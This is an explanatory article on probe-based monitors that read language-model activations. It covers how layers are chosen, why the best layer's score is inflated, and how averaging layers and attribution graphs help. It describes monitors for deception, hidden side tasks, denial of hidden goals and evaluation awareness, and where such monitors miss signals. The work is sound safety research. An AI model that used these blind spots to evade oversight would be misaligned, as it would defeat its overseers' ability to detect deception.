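To build a probe-based monitor, developers collect examples with and without whatever they want to catch, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. They run the model on these examples, train a classifier on its activations, and set a threshold that keeps false alarms rare on ordinary traffic. The model computes the activations anyway, so the monitor adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier the size of Gemma 3 4B.

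Developers usually choose the layer with a sweep, training a probe at every layer and keeping the one that scores best. A common score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical sweep across all 32 layers of a model, which picked the earliest layer with the highest AUROC in cross-validation on the training data. According to the same paper, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) also compared trained probes to select a layer for detecting strategic deception, but their linear probes used logistic regression instead of a simpler formula based on averages.

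### First readable, most readable, acted on

In the four-layer network that detects whether two inputs are both 1, a probe along $c$ can read the result after layer 1. The signal reaches full strength after layer 2, and layer 4 acts on it. A sweep could identify layers 1 and 2, but it would not show that layer 4 is where the network acts on the signal.

Even the first readable layer is hard to find. One rule is to take the first three consecutive layers where a probe scores above a threshold, set so that a probe trained on shuffled labels exceeds it only 5% of the time at any one layer. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on artificial data with 65 stages, in which a weak signal first appeared at stage 20. When the noise at neighbouring stages was strongly correlated (0.9), the rule put the start of the signal at stage 1.

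If the noise at each layer were independent, shuffled labels would pass at three given layers in a row only once in 8,000 tries. But neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so a chance pass at one layer tends to come with a pass at the next. In a 48-layer model that predicts protein structures, shuffled labels met the three-layer rule in 12% to 17% of runs and a five-layer rule in only 4% to 7%. Even under the five-layer rule, the property that Rahimimovassagh and colleagues were looking for was readable at all 48 layers. Its first readable layer was therefore the first layer of the model, which does not show where the model develops the property further.

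The most readable layer varies with the model and the property. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) examined the language models GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On the test where the choice of layer mattered, the last layer was never best, and layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) fixed a middle layer before looking at any test data. That layer was best for three of six models, and its AUROC was 0.04 to 0.08 below the best for the other three. A bad choice can lower AUROC much more. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), a probe for conflicts between a prompt and information the model learned in training had an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 28 and 0.53 at layer 22.

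Finding the layer that acts on a property requires an intervention. In Okamoto and Sarti's conversations, for example, a probe could read the partner's expertise at some layers, but changing it had an effect only at others.

### Why the best layer looks too good

Suppose that a model has 40 layers and that probes at all of them have a true AUROC of 0.90. The test set is limited, so each measured score has a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of 40 lies on average 2.16 standard errors above zero. The best layer will therefore score about

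$$0.90 + 2.16 \times 0.02 = 0.943$$

A researcher who reports layer 23 as the best, with an AUROC of 0.943, overstates the score by 0.04 and singles out a layer that is no better than the rest.

Correlation between layers reduces this bias. If the errors at any two layers have correlation $\rho$, the average excess is

$$2.16 \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With $\rho=0.9$ it falls to 0.014. Real layers usually have correlated errors, because researchers test them on the same examples and the layers' streams share much of their content.

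The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of examples and measure its score on another. The luck that made layer 23 score highest doesn't carry over to new examples, so its score on them averages 0.90. This corrects the score, but the choice of layer 23 is still arbitrary. The correction also works only if the second set plays no part in any choice. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) stresses that calling data a test set does not make the estimate unbiased if the data was used to select a model.

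When data is scarce, each part of it can be used in turn for scoring while the rest is used to choose the layer. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) divided its data into three parts and scored each part at the layer that did best on the other two. It probed 12 layers per model, and selection gave the best layer an apparent advantage of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The bias was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings. Choosing the layer on separate data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer that had seemed better than the model's output turned out to be worse.

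Choosing the best-scoring layer can also make a property look local. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) probes 20 models for signs that they can tell a test from ordinary use, and treats a large gap between the best layer and the average layer as evidence that the signal is localized. In the 2-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 2, the best of 25 layers had an AUROC of 0.67 and the average was 0.50. With 26 test examples of each kind, the standard error at chance would be about 0.08, and 25 independent layers with no signal would produce a best score of about 0.66. The gap alone therefore can't rule out chance, though the same gap on a larger test set would make chance a less plausible explanation.

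A fairer test shuffles the labels many times, repeats the whole sweep after each shuffle, and compares the best layer's score on the real labels with the best scores from the shuffled sweeps. The conflict probe passed this test ($p=0.0005$). But it beat arbitrary directions at no more than two of the 21 layers tested, so the researchers rejected the claim that most layers carried a usable signal.

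### One layer or many

Two systems built for deployed models handle the choice differently. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) read a single layer from the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They did not compare probes on every layer, which they list as a limitation. They did train each kind of probe with 100 random seeds and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. On separate test data, choosing the seed this way reduced the loss by 0.008 on average compared with the median seed, while the best kind of probe beat a simple linear one by 0.039.

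Cunningham and colleagues made that comparison on Claude Sonnet 4. Their probe joins the activations of all layers into one long vector. Among about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, about 1.4% succeeded without the probe flagging them. Probes on fewer layers consistently did worse, though they also had fewer weights to train.

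In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small probe at each layer to predict whether a statement was false. They compared using only the layer that did best on the training data with averaging the scores of all layers equally. Averaging did better in all 18 combinations of model and test, by 0.55 to 5.15 percentage points of AUROC. Mean AUROC rose from 87.5% to 89.7%. Learning a weight for each layer gave 89.6%, so the gain came from reading more layers and not from a more flexible rule for combining them. The best single layer was also unstable. For Qwen2.5-7B on one test, five training splits gave five different best layers.

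A short calculation shows why averaging helps and why the gain is limited. Suppose that $m$ layers separate true from false statements equally well, and that the noise in their scores has correlation $r$ between any two layers. Averaging then multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio (the gap between the two classes divided by the spread within them) by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{r+(1-r)/m}}$$

For 40 layers and $r=0.8$, this is an improvement of 11%. At that $r$, adding more layers could never raise it above 12%. The average improvement that Guo and colleagues measured was also 11%.

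The evidence on deception is less clear. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts to recognise statements that a model believes to be false. All the probes draw on six layers, spaced evenly from 30% to 90% of the model's depth. The simplest version averages separate linear probes, while the most complex is a small transformer that compares activations across tokens and layers. The paper tested them on agents that sometimes pursued a hidden side task. On most of the larger models, the versions scored within 0.05 AUROC of one another, but on Kimi K3 the transformer probe reached 0.98 and the average of linear probes 0.89. The transformer probe also reads many tokens, whereas each linear probe reads only one, so the difference may have little to do with layers.

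All of these gains could occur even if only one layer computed the property. If one layer writes a feature and it persists, later layers add different noise around it, and averaging readings from several layers removes some of that noise.

A monitor whose probe reads several layers might detect information that later layers can't use. For example, layers 4 and 9 can add different vectors to the residual stream on two inputs and still produce the same total. Layer 10 receives only that total, but a probe that reads the stream after both layer 4 and layer 9 can tell the two inputs apart.

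### Tracing what feeds a probe

A sweep measures how well each probe works without explaining why. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace the computation behind a probe's score. They use cross-layer transcoders to draw an attribution graph, as other researchers do for a model's next token, but make the probe's score the target:

$$S(x_\ell) = \theta^\top x_\ell$$

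Here $x_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $\theta$ is the direction between the average activations of positive and negative examples. The graph shows which latents raised or lowered the score on a particular prompt.

Palit and colleagues look for the layer at which the average score of positive examples rises most in one step, provided that accuracy there is close to its peak. They don't simply choose the layer with the most accurate probe, because a probe may be accurate at a layer that only retains information earlier layers wrote. In Gemma-2-2B, the steepest rise was at layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for multi-step reasoning and 14 for truthfulness. Toxicity was readable from early layers onwards, long before its steepest rise. Palit and colleagues interpret the rise as the model actively forming the concept. But the model could also be amplifying a concept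 it has already formed, and some of the rise may reflect the general growth in the residual stream's magnitude, since the score is a dot product.

Next, they removed the latents that were in the probe's graph but not in the next-token graph. For toxicity, the average score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next token never changed. Removing the latents found only in the next-token graph changed the token every time but left the score at 101.8. The toxicity probe relies partly on latents that the model did not need for its next token, although they might matter for later ones. The separation was weaker for truthfulness, where removing the latents found only in the probe's graph changed the next token in 25% of cases.

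The graphs also suggest what a probe responds to, which a sweep cannot do. The reasoning probe was 87.6% accurate at layer 15. In its graphs, a latent at layer 11 appeared for 71 prompts that required reasoning and for none that required only recall, but it responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual". The probe may therefore be partly detecting how a question is phrased. For toxicity, the most informative latents were at layer 0 and responded to insults and slurs. An early layer is plausible for a property closely tied to particular words, but cross-layer transcoders can also attribute to early layers computation that happens in later ones.

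Cross-layer transcoders can also flag anomalies without a probe. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to use hints in multiple-choice questions without mentioning them in its written reasoning. They then applied transcoders trained on the original model to the fine-tuned one and looked for errors in reconstructing its activations, which were concentrated in layers 20 to 23. However, the part specific to the hints was only about a tenth of the total change, and the method could not distinguish it from harmless changes in format. An auditor can therefore use the method to find where fine-tuning changed the computation, but not to determine whether the change is dangerous.

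### What an alarm or a silence shows

Detection requires only that the property is readable. If a probe at layer 12 catches 95% of harmful requests in a held-out test that resembles real traffic, the result holds whether layer 12 computed the feature, received it from earlier layers or contributed a tenth of it. But the test may not resemble real traffic. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight probes from earlier work on examples that separated truth from things that usually accompany it, such as following instructions. Every probe failed at least one of the paper's three tests. A layer sweep doesn't prevent this, since it may just find the layer where the accompanying property is easiest to read.

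It is much harder to infer anything when a monitor detects nothing. If a feature's direction changes from layer to layer, a probe trained a few layers earlier can read zero even though the feature is still at full strength. If two layers write a feature jointly, a probe on either layer's output alone may be unable to distinguish it from another feature. A monitor that checked only layer 22 for conflicts between prompt and memory would have detected almost nothing, although the signal was strong at layer 28.

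A negative result from a monitor is more informative when the monitor reads more layers, but it is still not conclusive. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on eight models trained to deny a hidden goal. On one of these models, a probe that read six layers had an AUROC of only 0.63. This rose to 0.93 when the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. The researchers suggest that without the example, the model may not have represented its denial as false, so there would have been nothing for the probe to find at any layer.

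An alarm does not show that the probed layer causes the behaviour. The toxicity probe at layer 22 responded to a signal that could lose more than half its strength without changing the next word. Developers who also want to change a behaviour therefore need to choose the layer for that separately, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* did.
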